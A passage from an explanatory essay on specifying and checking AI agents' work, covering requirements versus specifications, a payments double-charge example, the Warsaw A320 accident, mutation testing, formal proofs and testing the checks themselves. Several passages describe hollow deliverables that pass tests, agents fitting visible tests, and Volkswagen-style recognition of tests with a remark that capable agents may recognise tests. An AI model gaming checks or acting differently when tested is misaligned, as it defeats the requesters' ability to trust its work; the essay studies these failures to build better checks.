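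Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments, but the computer controlling the turnstile can't detect an entry. It receives a signal for each coin and each push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. S can therefore refer only to coins, pushes and locks. Roughly, the computer has to lock the barrier before pushes can exceed coins. K connects pushes to entries: each entry needs its own push, and nobody can push a locked barrier.

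K also includes the fact that hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the computer has that long to lock the barrier after the last paid push. If the damping wore out and visitors could push again after half a second, a computer that took 700 milliseconds would still meet S but would let people in free. A turnstile that never unlocked would also keep entries from exceeding payments, so Jackson and Zave add a second requirement, that the machine must not keep out anyone who has paid.

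Under one definition, a specification may mention only events that the machine and the environment share, constrain only what the machine controls, and depend only on the past and present. Many requests to agents break these rules. "Write a report that persuades the board" constrains the board, which the agent doesn't control, and "write tests that catch next year's mistakes" depends on the future. Both can be good requirements, but someone has to derive a specification from them before anyone can check the work on delivery.

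### How a customer pays twice

Suppose the payments module sends a charge to its provider, the outside firm that charges the card, and the connection drops. The module can't determine whether the charge went through. To make retries safe, the module attaches a key to each request, an identifier unique to one purchase.

- R: no customer pays twice for the same purchase.
- S: every retry sends the same key as the first attempt.
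- K: the provider treats a repeated key as the same charge.

By S, all the module's requests for one purchase carry the same key. By K, the provider makes at most one charge for that key. So the customer pays at most once, provided nothing else in the company can charge her for the purchase. The list left out this last assumption, which becomes apparent when we try to write out the proof.

Suppose the provider deletes keys after 24 hours. A customer buys a coat for $80 at 10:00 on Monday. The provider charges her card, but its reply gets lost, and the module's retry system breaks down. Engineers repair it on Tuesday, and at 11:00 the module tries again with the same key. The provider no longer recognises the key, so it charges her another $80. R fails even though S holds, because K was false.

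This test checks S:

```python
def test_retry_reuses_key():
    purchase = buy(item="coat", amount=80)
    first = request_charge(purchase)
    retry = request_charge(purchase)
    assert retry.key == first.key
```

It passes whether the provider keeps keys for a day or forever, and no check confined to S can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the same Monday and Tuesday happen with two providers, only one of which deletes keys. Until the retry arrives, the module has received the same messages from both, so it sends both the same requests at the same times. A check that only tests whether those requests meet S must give the same result for both, even though the customer pays twice only when the provider deletes keys.

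A more realistic test may not help either. Programmers often write a simulated provider so that their tests don't move real money. If the agent's simulated provider stores keys forever, the agent has built K into the test, and a retry after 25 simulated hours will still produce a single charge. To simulate the provider correctly, the agent would have to read the real provider's documentation or try a late retry on the real system.

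Once the company knows that keys expire, it can change both statements. K becomes "the provider remembers a key for at least 24 hours". S becomes "every retry sends the same key within 23 hours of the first attempt, and the module passes anything still unsettled to a member of staff". The spare hour allows for slow connections and clocks that are out of sync. A check on the new S would catch a module that retries on Tuesday. But R now also depends on the member of staff finding out whether the first charge went through before charging the customer again.

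The original module was hollow compliance by the definition used here, because it passed the check without preventing double charges. But the agent may have done exactly what the company asked. Fault depends on who assumed that keys last forever, which may be hard to establish. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* that coding agents often fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. One developer told them that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". They also note that someone reading the finished code can't easily tell the agent's assumptions from the developer's.

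### The Warsaw landing

A false assumption of this kind contributed to an accident on 14 September 1993, when Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Two of the 70 people on board died.

After landing, an A320 uses ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift), thrust reversers and wheel brakes to slow down. Deploying the spoilers or reversers fully in flight would be dangerous, so the aircraft's computers have to keep them closed until it is on the ground. The computers can't observe this directly, and the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the signals they had to rely on instead.

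| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both |
| Thrust reversers | Compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speeds on both main landing gears above 80% of a reference speed |

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement R is that these devices work when the aircraft is on the runway and that the spoilers and reversers stay closed in the air. The specification S consists of the rules in the table. The domain knowledge K is that when an aircraft lands, its weight soon compresses both shock absorbers and its wheels soon spin up.

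At Warsaw this took too long. The crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. They landed in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, banking to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still producing so much lift that the left gear did not touch down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, according to the recorders. The spoilers and reversers then began to deploy, as designed, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

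The commission found the aircraft serviceable. The computers would presumably have passed a test of whether they followed their rules, even if the test had used a recording of this landing as input. The aircraft covered 755 metres in those nine seconds, and the commission calculated that it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. The delay may therefore have been decisive, although braking earlier, from a higher speed, would have taken more room.

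The commission nevertheless gave the crew's decisions as the cause, and treated the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual as contributing factors. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. It is also debatable whether an aircraft with one wheel lightly touching the runway is "on the ground". If it isn't, the fault lies partly in R, which doesn't settle what should happen between being in the air and being on the ground.

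Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, suggests that the accident might have resulted from a simpler false assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This fails during aquaplaning, when tyres slide on a layer of water. An analysis published by the University of Bielefeld also attributes part of the delay to aquaplaning, together with the excess lift. But the reversers didn't depend on wheel speed, and the spoilers depended on it only while the shock absorbers weren't both compressed, so the lift was probably at least as important as the water.

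The commission recommended that Airbus look into letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the conditions aren't met. The system would then rely on the pilots' judgment instead of the shock absorbers, but pilots can also be wrong. The Warsaw crew apparently believed that both landing gears were already on the runway.

To find such assumptions in advance, van Lamsweerde recommends negating each important one and looking for ways the negation could come true. In his example, a car's software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to start. But the air conditioning can also speed up the engine, so the handbrake might release on a hot day when the driver doesn't want to start. For the payments module, the same method means looking for cases where a provider might treat a repeated key as a new charge, such as after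 the key expires or after a switch to a backup provider. The list of cases could go on indefinitely, so someone has to judge which ones are likely and serious enough to deal with.

### Performance specifications

Engineers who buy equipment have long had to decide how much of a design to dictate. MIL-STD-961, the US Department of Defense's standard for writing specifications, defines a performance specification as one that gives the required results and the criteria for verifying them, but not the methods for achieving them. A performance specification should also cover the conditions in which the item has to work and how it connects to other equipment. A detail specification prescribes things like materials or methods of construction. If a specification contains both kinds of requirement, the standard classes it as a detail specification.

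Suppose an army needs a battery for a radio. A detail specification might prescribe the battery's chemistry and the thickness of its casing. A performance specification might require the battery to fit the radio's existing compartment and run the radio for 24 hours at −20 °C. It might also state that the army will test this by discharging ten batteries in a cold chamber. A manufacturer with a better chemistry could then offer it. The battery's size is a matter of form, but it belongs in the performance specification because the battery has to fit the radio.

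The standard has one section for requirements and another for verification, which makes it easy to see whether a requirement has no test. The same layout would help with requests to agents. For example, it would make it obvious that "The report should be useful to the board" has no matching test.

A performance specification is a specification in Jackson and Zave's sense because it describes what the product does, not what the buyer wants to happen in the world. The army wants its patrols to stay in contact. A 24-hour battery achieves this only if patrols return within a day, and testing the battery in a cold chamber won't show that patrols now last two days. Asking for results instead of methods gives the supplier more freedom, but the buyer still has to get K right.

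### A procedure for AI tasks

The same scheme can guide a request to an AI agent. The table applies it to the payments tests, with R narrowed to double charges to keep the example short.

| Step | For the payments tests |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the user and the use | The engineers run the tests after every change and stop the release if one fails |
| 2. State R | No change to the module makes a customer pay twice for the same purchase |
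| 3. List K | The engineers do stop the release; the provider remembers keys for 24 hours; staff look up unsettled charges before charging again; nothing else charges cards |
| 4. Derive S | The tests fail on any version of the module that changes the key on a retry or retries after 23 hours, and pass on versions that do neither |
| 5. Attach a check to each part of S | Run the tests on one version with each fault and on a correct version |
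| 6. Say who watches K | The head of payments rereads the provider's terms every month; the release manager reviews any release that went ahead after a failed test |

The fourth step involves most of the thinking, because S has to be strong enough for R to follow from S and K together. If R doesn't follow, either the request or the list of assumptions has a gap. The company can also ask whether R would still follow without some part of S. R would still follow without a requirement for fifty tests with 90% coverage, so those numbers need some other justification.

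The procedure also works for documents. Anna needs to avoid losing her tax break by accident, so the advice has to state the date after which she no longer qualifies. Anyone can check whether a date is there, and a tax expert can check whether it is right. K includes the assumptions that Anna reads the advice and that the law doesn't change before she sells.

But Anna couldn't have written that specification herself, because she didn't know about the deadline. Requesters often ask for help with things they don't understand, so it is unreasonable to expect them to complete all six steps. They can usually supply the first two, and the agent can then propose K and S. Anna could at least correct an agent that wrote "I assume you will sell by January 2027".

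How to monitor an assumption depends on its type. Van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold because of natural laws from hypotheses about the world and expectations of people. Natural laws need no monitoring. Hypotheses, such as how long a provider keeps keys, need rechecking. Expectations, such as engineers stopping a release, may need a written procedure so that the people involved know what everyone else is relying on. Van Lamsweerde also recommends recording which specifications depend on which assumptions. If the provider cut its limit to 12 hours, the company would see from this record that it needs to change its 23-hour limit on retries.

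Because nobody can list every assumption, the company should also check whether R holds in practice. It could compare each day's purchases with the provider's record of charges and look for duplicate charges. This would detect a failed assumption that nobody had written down. The comparison comes too late for the first customers affected, but the company can refund them and stop the problem from spreading.

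Checks of this kind seem to be rare. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, studied developers who write a specification before an agent writes the code. The developers said they compared the code with the specification mainly when they completed a change, not over time. Even a daily comparison would miss a change in the provider's policy, because the code and the specification would still agree.

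### Whether this costs more than the task

An obvious objection is that someone could finish many tasks in the time it takes to write all this down. Writing a specification is worthwhile if

Δp × L > c,

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of failure, L is the cost of a failure and c is the cost of writing and maintaining the specification. Suppose the six steps take an engineer 20 minutes, at a cost of about $35. If a wave of double charges would cost the company $10,000, the steps pay for themselves by reducing its probability by 0.35 percentage points. If the task is a script that somebody will run once and whose failure would waste $20 of their time, the steps can't pay for themselves at all.

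The objection is therefore right about many small tasks. For other tasks, whether it holds depends on how much specifications reduce failures, and there is still little evidence on that.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with varying amounts of detail in the task description. Cutting a full specification with eight sections down to a short user story raised the agent's costs by 29.7% but didn't measurably change the share of tasks it solved. A typical run cost between 12 and 56 cents, depending on how much the model reasoned, so the full specification saved at most about 17 cents per run, which is less than a minute of an engineer's time costs.

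Removing the acceptance scenarios section, which describes what should happen in particular situations, increased the number of steps the agent took by 7%. Removing the success criteria section, which states the same requirements more abstractly, made no measurable difference. With the model set to reason briefly, the cheapest description on four of the five tasks was the output of the failing tests. Anyone with only a minute to write a request should probably use it to give a concrete case, such as "if the first attempt was 25 hours ago, do not send the charge".

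Removing the section on assumptions also had little effect, but this is weak evidence against listing K. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so a better description could hardly have raised its success rate. The benchmark's tests also check only how the code behaves in a fixed environment, so the study would have recorded no benefit even if a specification's warning that keys expire had prevented double charges in real use.

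Claudino and colleagues studied a longer period. They scored the specifications in 114 open-source projects and compared the best third with the worst third. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of the changes in the projects with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. The projects with better specifications also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3, so they may have had fewer bugs to fix because more people were reviewing the code. Results for bug density were mixed, and Claudino and colleagues treat the associations only as a source of hypotheses.

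Specifications that a computer can run have also had mixed results. *CodeSpec* (2026) presents an agent that works from such specifications. On the full version of the FeatureBench benchmark, this agent completed 28 tasks, and a simple agent using the same model completed 25. The CodeSpec agent cost 16 cents per task and the simple agent 9. On another version, the CodeSpec agent completed only 17 tasks and the simple agent 24. The CodeSpec agent had the higher average pass rate on both versions. The agents may differ in other ways too, so the results don't isolate the effect of the specifications.

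The 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed also gave a mixed account. They reported that agents were more reliable but that planning and review took more time, and they used specifications mainly for new features. Many included implementation details, which may help an agent but quickly go out of date as the code changes. These findings are the practitioners' impressions rather than measurements of effort or failures.

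Some of the work is also easy to share between tasks. The provider's rule about keys applies to every agent task involving the payments module, so the company can write it down once in a file that every agent reads. The person making the next request then mostly has to state its use and its R, which may take two sentences. But someone still has to keep the file current, because an out-of-date entry would mislead every agent that reads it.

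## Methods for testing whether a deliverable performs its function

Once the payments company has specified that its tests must fail on faulty code, it has to check whether they do. Each method of checking misses a different kind of output that looks right but doesn't perform its function, so the company will usually want to use more than one.

### Using it as its users will

The most direct method is to use the deliverable through the same interface as its real users. An engineer would run the payments tests with the company's own test runner, and someone testing a library would write a small program that imports it. This catches outputs that only look complete, such as a spreadsheet with hand-typed totals that stay the same when the tester changes an entry.

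*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that manage email, calendars and reminders. An earlier benchmark tested scheduling by examining a calendar file the agent generated, so it could miss problems such as a lack of permission to edit the real calendar. *STAGE-Claw* lets agents work in real applications and then inspects what those applications contain. In 95.4% of the runs that didn't pass, the agent left out a change to an application, made it incompletely or sent it to the wrong place. A check on the agent's closing message could easily have missed these failures.

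The method covers only the uses the tester thinks of trying. It also fails if the tester takes the role of the wrong user, as happened with the Angular table, whose demo worked in a browser even though parts of the library were missing.

### Fault seeding

Fault seeding, or mutation testing, produces mutation scores. Suppose the company prepares 40 faulty versions of its payments module, each with one deliberate mistake. In one version, a refund raises the balance instead of lowering it. In another, a retry sends a new key. The company then runs two test suites on every version, the hollow one and a genuine one that compares balances.

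To see whether a suite also passes when it should, the company prepares ten harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or splitting a long function in two. Someone then suggests a third suite, with a single test:

```python
def test_module_unchanged():
    assert open("payments.py").read() == open("saved_copy.py").read()
```

These are the (invented) results:

| Suite | Coverage | Seeded faults caught, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 10 harmless changes |
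|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow | 92% | 3 | 0 |
| Genuine | 85% | 34 | 1 |
| Comparison with a saved copy | 0% | 40 | 10 |

The company's original requirement of 90% coverage would have accepted the hollow suite and rejected the genuine one. The three faults that the hollow suite caught all made the module crash. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) give no credit for accidental crashes when they measure how well tests check results, so the hollow suite would score zero by their rule.

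The genuine suite missed six faults. Two do not affect the module's behaviour, so no sensible test could catch them. The other four involve retries after 23 hours, which the suite does not test. The company can ask the agent to add tests for these retries, which is more useful than asking for another 5% of coverage.

The saved copy catches every fault, even the two that do nothing, but it is useless because it fails after every change an engineer makes. *Ockhamareto* (2026) describes a method for training agents that rewards whole suites for the number of faults they catch, and individual tests for the extra faults each one catches. A reward that counted only caught faults would favour the saved copy over the genuine suite, unless developers also penalised false alarms.

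It is hard to say what score is good enough. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) compared tests that Claude wrote while building a real tool with tests from Django and pandas, two large open-source projects. Leith reran each test after undoing the code change that had accompanied it. The AI-written tests detected the reversal 96.6% of the time, Django's 97.7% and pandas' 95.4%. But when Leith seeded artificial faults in the same changed lines, the individual tests caught only 53%, 48% and 45% of them, respectively.

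So a test can do what its author wanted and still miss half of the seeded faults nearby. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, since programmers often write a test to catch the bug they have just fixed. The comparison is still good evidence that AI-written tests can detect faults. It also suggests that the company should compare suites on the same 40 faults rather than treat 85% as an absolute score.

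Seeding also assumes that the module already works. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) studied about 101,000 tests by 11 models for code with known real bugs. When a model had seen the correct code, coverage and mutation scores gave some indication of which models' tests would catch the real bugs. The study found little sign that the number of tests explained this, unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes's study of human-written tests. When a model had seen the buggy code, coverage was no longer reliable, and mutation testing didn't apply because it requires tests that pass on the starting version. If the payments module already allows refunds larger than the original charge, a test that checks that such refunds go through will pass, and will then flag any change that forbids them as a fault.

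### Ablation

Ablation, which confirmed that parts of the Angular library were unused, also works on test suites. The company could delete the comparisons from a suite and repeat the fault seeding. The genuine suite's score would fall sharply, while the hollow suite has no comparisons to delete. The company could also remove the body of a function in the payments module and see whether any test fails. Shi and colleagues mention earlier research on "pseudo-tested" methods, which tests run but whose logic can be removed without any test failing.

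To test whether a report's 20-page risk analysis affects decisions, a company can give some managers the full report and others a version without the analysis. If both groups make the same decisions, the analysis may be there only for show.

A part may also seem useless because something else does the same job. If two tests check refunds, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, although deleting both would lower it. A part meant for emergencies can seem useless too, since removing a building's sprinklers changes nothing on a day without a fire. Ablation also doesn't show whether a part does its job correctly, because a report's conclusion may depend heavily on a table that is wrong.

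### Properties and relations

An ordinary test checks one example, such as a refund of 30 from a charge of 100. A property-based test states a rule and lets the computer generate examples. With the Python library Hypothesis, a test for refunds could look like this:

```python
@given(charged=integers(1, 10000), refunded=integers(1, 10000))
def test_refund_subtracts(charged, refunded):
    assume(refunded <= charged)
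    payment = charge(card="test-card", amount=charged)
    refund(payment, amount=refunded)
    assert payment.balance == charged - refunded
```

This catches code that works only for the examples in the request, such as a `refund` function that always sets the balance to 70. It also helps correct a weakness that Shi and colleagues found in 14,320 AI-written tests for Java code, which mostly used normal inputs. The tests included empty inputs in 39% of the cases where those were relevant, missing values in 35% and negative numbers in 24%. But the generator has to produce unusual inputs too, and the test above doesn't cover a refund of zero or one larger than the charge.

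When the tester doesn't know the right answer, a metamorphic test can check whether the answers to related questions differ as they should. Anna, for example, may not know when her tax break expires, but if she had moved out of her condo six months later, the deadline should be about six months later too. She could ask the agent about both move-out dates and compare the answers. An agent that gave general advice without working out the deadline would fail.

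Metamorphic tests miss any mistake that preserves the relation they check. For example, a test might check that refunding 10 and then 20 leaves the same balance as refunding 30. A function that does nothing would pass, and so would one that adds refunds to the balance instead of subtracting them.

### Withheld and varied tests

If an agent can see the tests for its work, it can write something that fits those tests and little else. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele and Saad (2026) gave a language model a programming problem, a correct solution and some basic tests, and asked for a faulty version that would still pass those tests. On two sets of short problems, 87.7% and 79.1% of the faulty versions passed all the basic tests and failed a more thorough set. Kiele and Saad wanted to find gaps in test suites, but their results also show how loosely a few visible tests can constrain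 a program.

The obvious remedy is to withhold some tests. In *STAGE-Claw*, the agent sees the task and the applications but not the expected result or the program that checks it. The company can also vary the tests, changing the amounts, cards and order of events each time so that an agent can't pass by remembering the answers.

An agent can still learn a lot about withheld tests if it may submit its work 100 times and sees its score each time. Using several versions of a test helps only with the features that differ between them. If every payment in every version is in dollars, no test will reveal that the module mishandles yen, which has no cents. The company should also withhold only the test cases and give the agent all the requirements.

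### Trials with real users

A trial gives the deliverable to the people it is for and observes what they do with it. The payments company could hold a drill in which a manager puts a fault into a copy of the module and an engineer prepares a release as usual. If the tests fail but the engineer releases the code anyway, because the suite raises so many false alarms that everyone ignores it, the tests aren't preventing faulty releases. Fault seeding would miss this problem because it doesn't involve the engineer.

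Trials are especially useful for documents. Ten people in Anna's position could read the agent's advice and then say by what date they would sell. This would reveal advice that is accurate but leaves readers unaware of the deadline.

Small trials miss uncommon problems. If a report misleads one reader in 20, a trial with ten readers has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Readers can also be satisfied with a report that fails them later, so recording what they decide is a better test than asking whether they found it helpful.

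Users can also help before the work is finished. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. If someone asks for the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" shows that the user doesn't want repeats, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep them. In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written programs without TiCoder and 84% with it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but it suggests that people can often recognise what they want in an example before they can state it as a rule.

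### Formal proof

All of these methods try a limited number of cases, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. The programmer writes a specification in a precise language. It usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the output. Software called a verifier then checks a proof that the program meets the postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition.

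The proof is only as useful as the specification. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that is supposed to sort a list. Suppose the postcondition requires the output to be in order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. A valid proof could therefore show that the program meets its specification even though it is useless for sorting.

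The specification also has to require that each value appear equally often in the input and the output. If it required only that every value in one list also appear in the other, a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and still meet the specification.

Experts make this kind of mistake too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required the result to contain only shared elements, without repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfied it because the specification didn't require the result to include every shared element.

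*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test of a specification's strength, based on how many outputs it allows for each input. It calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some permitted input. For example, a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order allows [], [1] and [5, 8] for the input [2, 1]. If it also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, it allows only [1, 2].

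To prove that a specification is strong, one tool calls the program twice on the same input and has a verifier try to prove that the two outputs are equal, using only the specification and not the code. To prove that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that also meets it but gives a different output on some input.

One specification was for a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. The specification required only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 also passed verification, although the original program returned 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

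A strong specification can still be wrong. For example, "sort the list in decreasing order" is strong, but it is wrong if the user wanted increasing order. A weak specification can be fine when several answers would do, since someone who asks for a shortest route may be happy with any of them. It can be a serious problem when only one answer is right. Silva and colleagues mention IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers, whose specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still passed verification. In a payments system, the same gap could charge a customer twice.

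### Do AI-written specifications say what was meant?

If an agent writes both a program and its specification, a proof may show only that the code agrees with the agent's own misunderstanding. Silva and colleagues applied their test to a benchmark in which a language model was asked to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem. Among files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labeled "strong" were actually weak. On another benchmark, which people had labeled, only 20 of 218 labels were wrong.

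In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications for Java code, most of them written by language models, that a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no requirement on the output. Misu and colleagues then tested the specifications on correct outputs and on deliberately altered ones. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted most of the correct outputs and rejected most of the altered ones. That figure is approximate, because the method agreed with human judges on only 67 of 100 specifications. Most of the models were also old by late 2026.

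Code may mislead the agent that is supposed to check it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty programs with the original requirements, without mentioning the faults, and had them write formal specifications. Because the programs were faulty, a specification faithful to the requirement should make verification fail. Each model wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs.

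However, few of the other specifications would have given false assurance. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, only 33 of the 903 faulty programs passed verification. In 27 of these cases, the specification described what the faulty code did instead of what was required. Many of the model's other specifications were invalid, wrong or too complicated for the researchers to classify, so some of the unclassified ones may have been right. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning, which probably lowered the results.

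When specifications are tested by proof, a low score can reflect difficulty with the proofs as well as with the specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write specifications for 164 short programming problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted the correct outputs and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems. But even when human experts wrote the specifications, the best model could complete the proofs for the correct outputs on only 30%, so the 28% is weak evidence of how good the model's specifications were.

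Proofs are easier in Dafny, a language whose verifier automates much of the proving. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the strongest model restored the missing proof hints in about 89% of the programs in one benchmark, all of which already had specifications. As proofs get easier, deciding what to prove will probably take more of the effort.

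Another model can help check the specification. Amster and colleagues suspect that a model that has just read "sort a list" will interpret the specification as describing sorting even if it doesn't. In their system, one model therefore translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. A single model given both the request and the specification scored 80% to 84%, depending on the formal language, and the two-step system scored 88% to 93%.

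Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the faithful specifications. In one language, the system caught only 88% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 96% for a single model with the same guidance. When the judge also saw the specification, the strongest judge gained nothing from the translation. A company could use the same method without formal proofs by having someone who hasn't seen the request read the payments tests and write down what the tests would catch.

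### Testing the check

A check can miss the failures it is meant to catch, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it. The tester runs it on some outputs known to be good and some that are deliberately wrong, and sees whether it passes the good ones and rejects the wrong ones.

*Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically tests its own checks. The system turns screen recordings of office work into tasks for agents, such as deciding how to appeal against a denied insurance claim. The check for each task consists of several smaller checks on what the application contains at the end, and in the simplest case an agent succeeds only if all of them pass. The system first carries out the task correctly and confirms that the check accepts the result. It then tries runs that the check must reject: one in which nothing changes, and others that enter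 a wrong value in a field, make the opposite decision or stop early.

The researchers also measured "check strength", the share of agent-entered values that would make a check fail if they were wrong. Written notes don't count, because a separate rubric covers them. The researchers compared their system with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running both on Claude Opus 5.5 with the same recordings.

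| Application | Check strength with Screen2Bench | Check strength with Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation of treatment | 100% | 82% |
| Appeals against denied claims | 100% | 77% |
| Orders for medical equipment | 100% | 63% |

Claude Code's checks would therefore have missed errors in over a third of the values in the equipment tasks. The perfect scores are less surprising, because Screen2Bench requires a check for every stored value. A separate scoring program tested whether each task was possible and whether its check accepted correct runs and rejected wrong ones. Thirty-seven of Screen2Bench's 40 tasks passed, compared with 6 of Claude Code's 46. Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that a check will catch every error.

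The choice of examples matters more than their number. If a check rejects all 20 wrong outputs in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that it would accept less than about 14% of such outputs. But wrong outputs that a tester creates on purpose aren't a random sample of agents' mistakes, so the payments company should include the most tempting failures, such as the hollow suite and the saved copy, not just an empty file.

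The good examples need variety too, or the tester won't notice when the judge wrongly rejects one. More than half of the faithful specifications in Amster and colleagues' benchmark are rewrites that keep the original's meaning, so a judge that rejects anything unusual will get a low score. For the payments tests, the company could include a suite that checks refunds correctly but has fewer tests and an unfamiliar layout.

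Such tests can be expensive. Liang and colleagues report that each accepted task in *STAGE-Claw* cost $35 to $40 to build and needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair. That is reasonable for a benchmark that many people will use, but too much for checking a five-minute job.

### Is every check a check on form?

A critic can argue that none of this escapes the original problem:

1. Any check examines a finite number of behaviours.
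2. For any finite set of behaviours, there could be an output that gets those right and everything else wrong.
3. So passing a functional check is just another visible feature that an output can have without doing its job, like having ten pages.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. US regulators approved cars using a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. This would ordinarily count as a functional test, because it measured the emissions the car was supposed to limit. But in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and switched the emissions controls fully on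 during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

With a formal proof, the objection applies to the specification instead of the program. The proof covers every input, which seems to avoid the first premise, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification matches what the user meant, and they can consider only a finite number of cases.

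The best reply to the second premise is that a hollow output that passes could exist but still be hard to make. Checks differ in whether performing the function is the easiest way to pass. If the check is a ten-page minimum, filling the pages is much easier than writing a useful report. Similarly, Volkswagen's software was cheaper than making the cars clean in all conditions, because the emissions test followed a published schedule that looked nothing like ordinary driving.

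The deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on real roads. A test that consists of ordinary driving is much harder for software to recognise, so the easiest way to pass it is probably to have clean exhaust on the road. The European Union added road tests to its approval process in 2017. These tests still cover a finite number of journeys, but they are much harder for a polluting car to pass.

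Random sampling lets a tester calculate how likely a flawed output is to pass. Suppose an output fails in a share q of the situations where people use it. If the tester draws n of those situations at random, the output passes every trial with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With 40 trials, an output that fails one time in ten has about a 1.5% chance of passing them all. So a limited number of trials can support a conclusion about untested situations, which a page count can't do.

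Repeated trials are more reliable for some deliverables than for others. An output that fails one time in 1,000 would pass all 40 trials 96% of the time, and in a payments module such a failure could be expensive. Testers also can't draw a random sample of next year's situations. The easiest way to pass depends on the agent as well. A more capable agent may find it easier to do the job properly, but may also find it easier to recognise a test.

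Some evidence suggests that agents can improve against a functional check without merely fitting its examples. When Misu and colleagues let three coding agents use their check as feedback, all three wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, measured on examples the agents had never seen. But the measurement used the same kind of check, so it would have missed any error that the method cannot detect.

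For the payments tests, the reply works fairly well if the company chooses the faults after the agent has delivered and mixes in harmless changes. A suite passes this check only if its tests fail when a refund goes wrong and still pass when an engineer only renames a variable. A suite probably can't do that reliably without comparing what the module does with what it should do. But if all the seeded faults are single-line mistakes, the company still won't know whether the tests would catch the errors of an engineer who misunderstood how refunds work and changed five functions to match.

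## When a specification should also fix form or process

Suppose a company asks an agent for tests that fail when its payments module is broken, and the agent delivers tests that catch every fault the company deliberately puts in the module. But the agent copied real customers' card numbers into the test file, and the tests report failures in a format the company's release software can't read. The tests do what the company asked for, but the company can't use them. A performance specification leaves the method to the supplier, but sometimes a requester has good reasons to dictate the form or the process as well.

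### When the work is part of the product

In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan compared photographs online and found that the signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, use this case to introduce texts whose value depends on how someone produced them. They distinguish three roles that the process can play:

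- Evidentiary: the text reveals something about its producer that is otherwise hard to see, as an exam essay reveals what a student knows.
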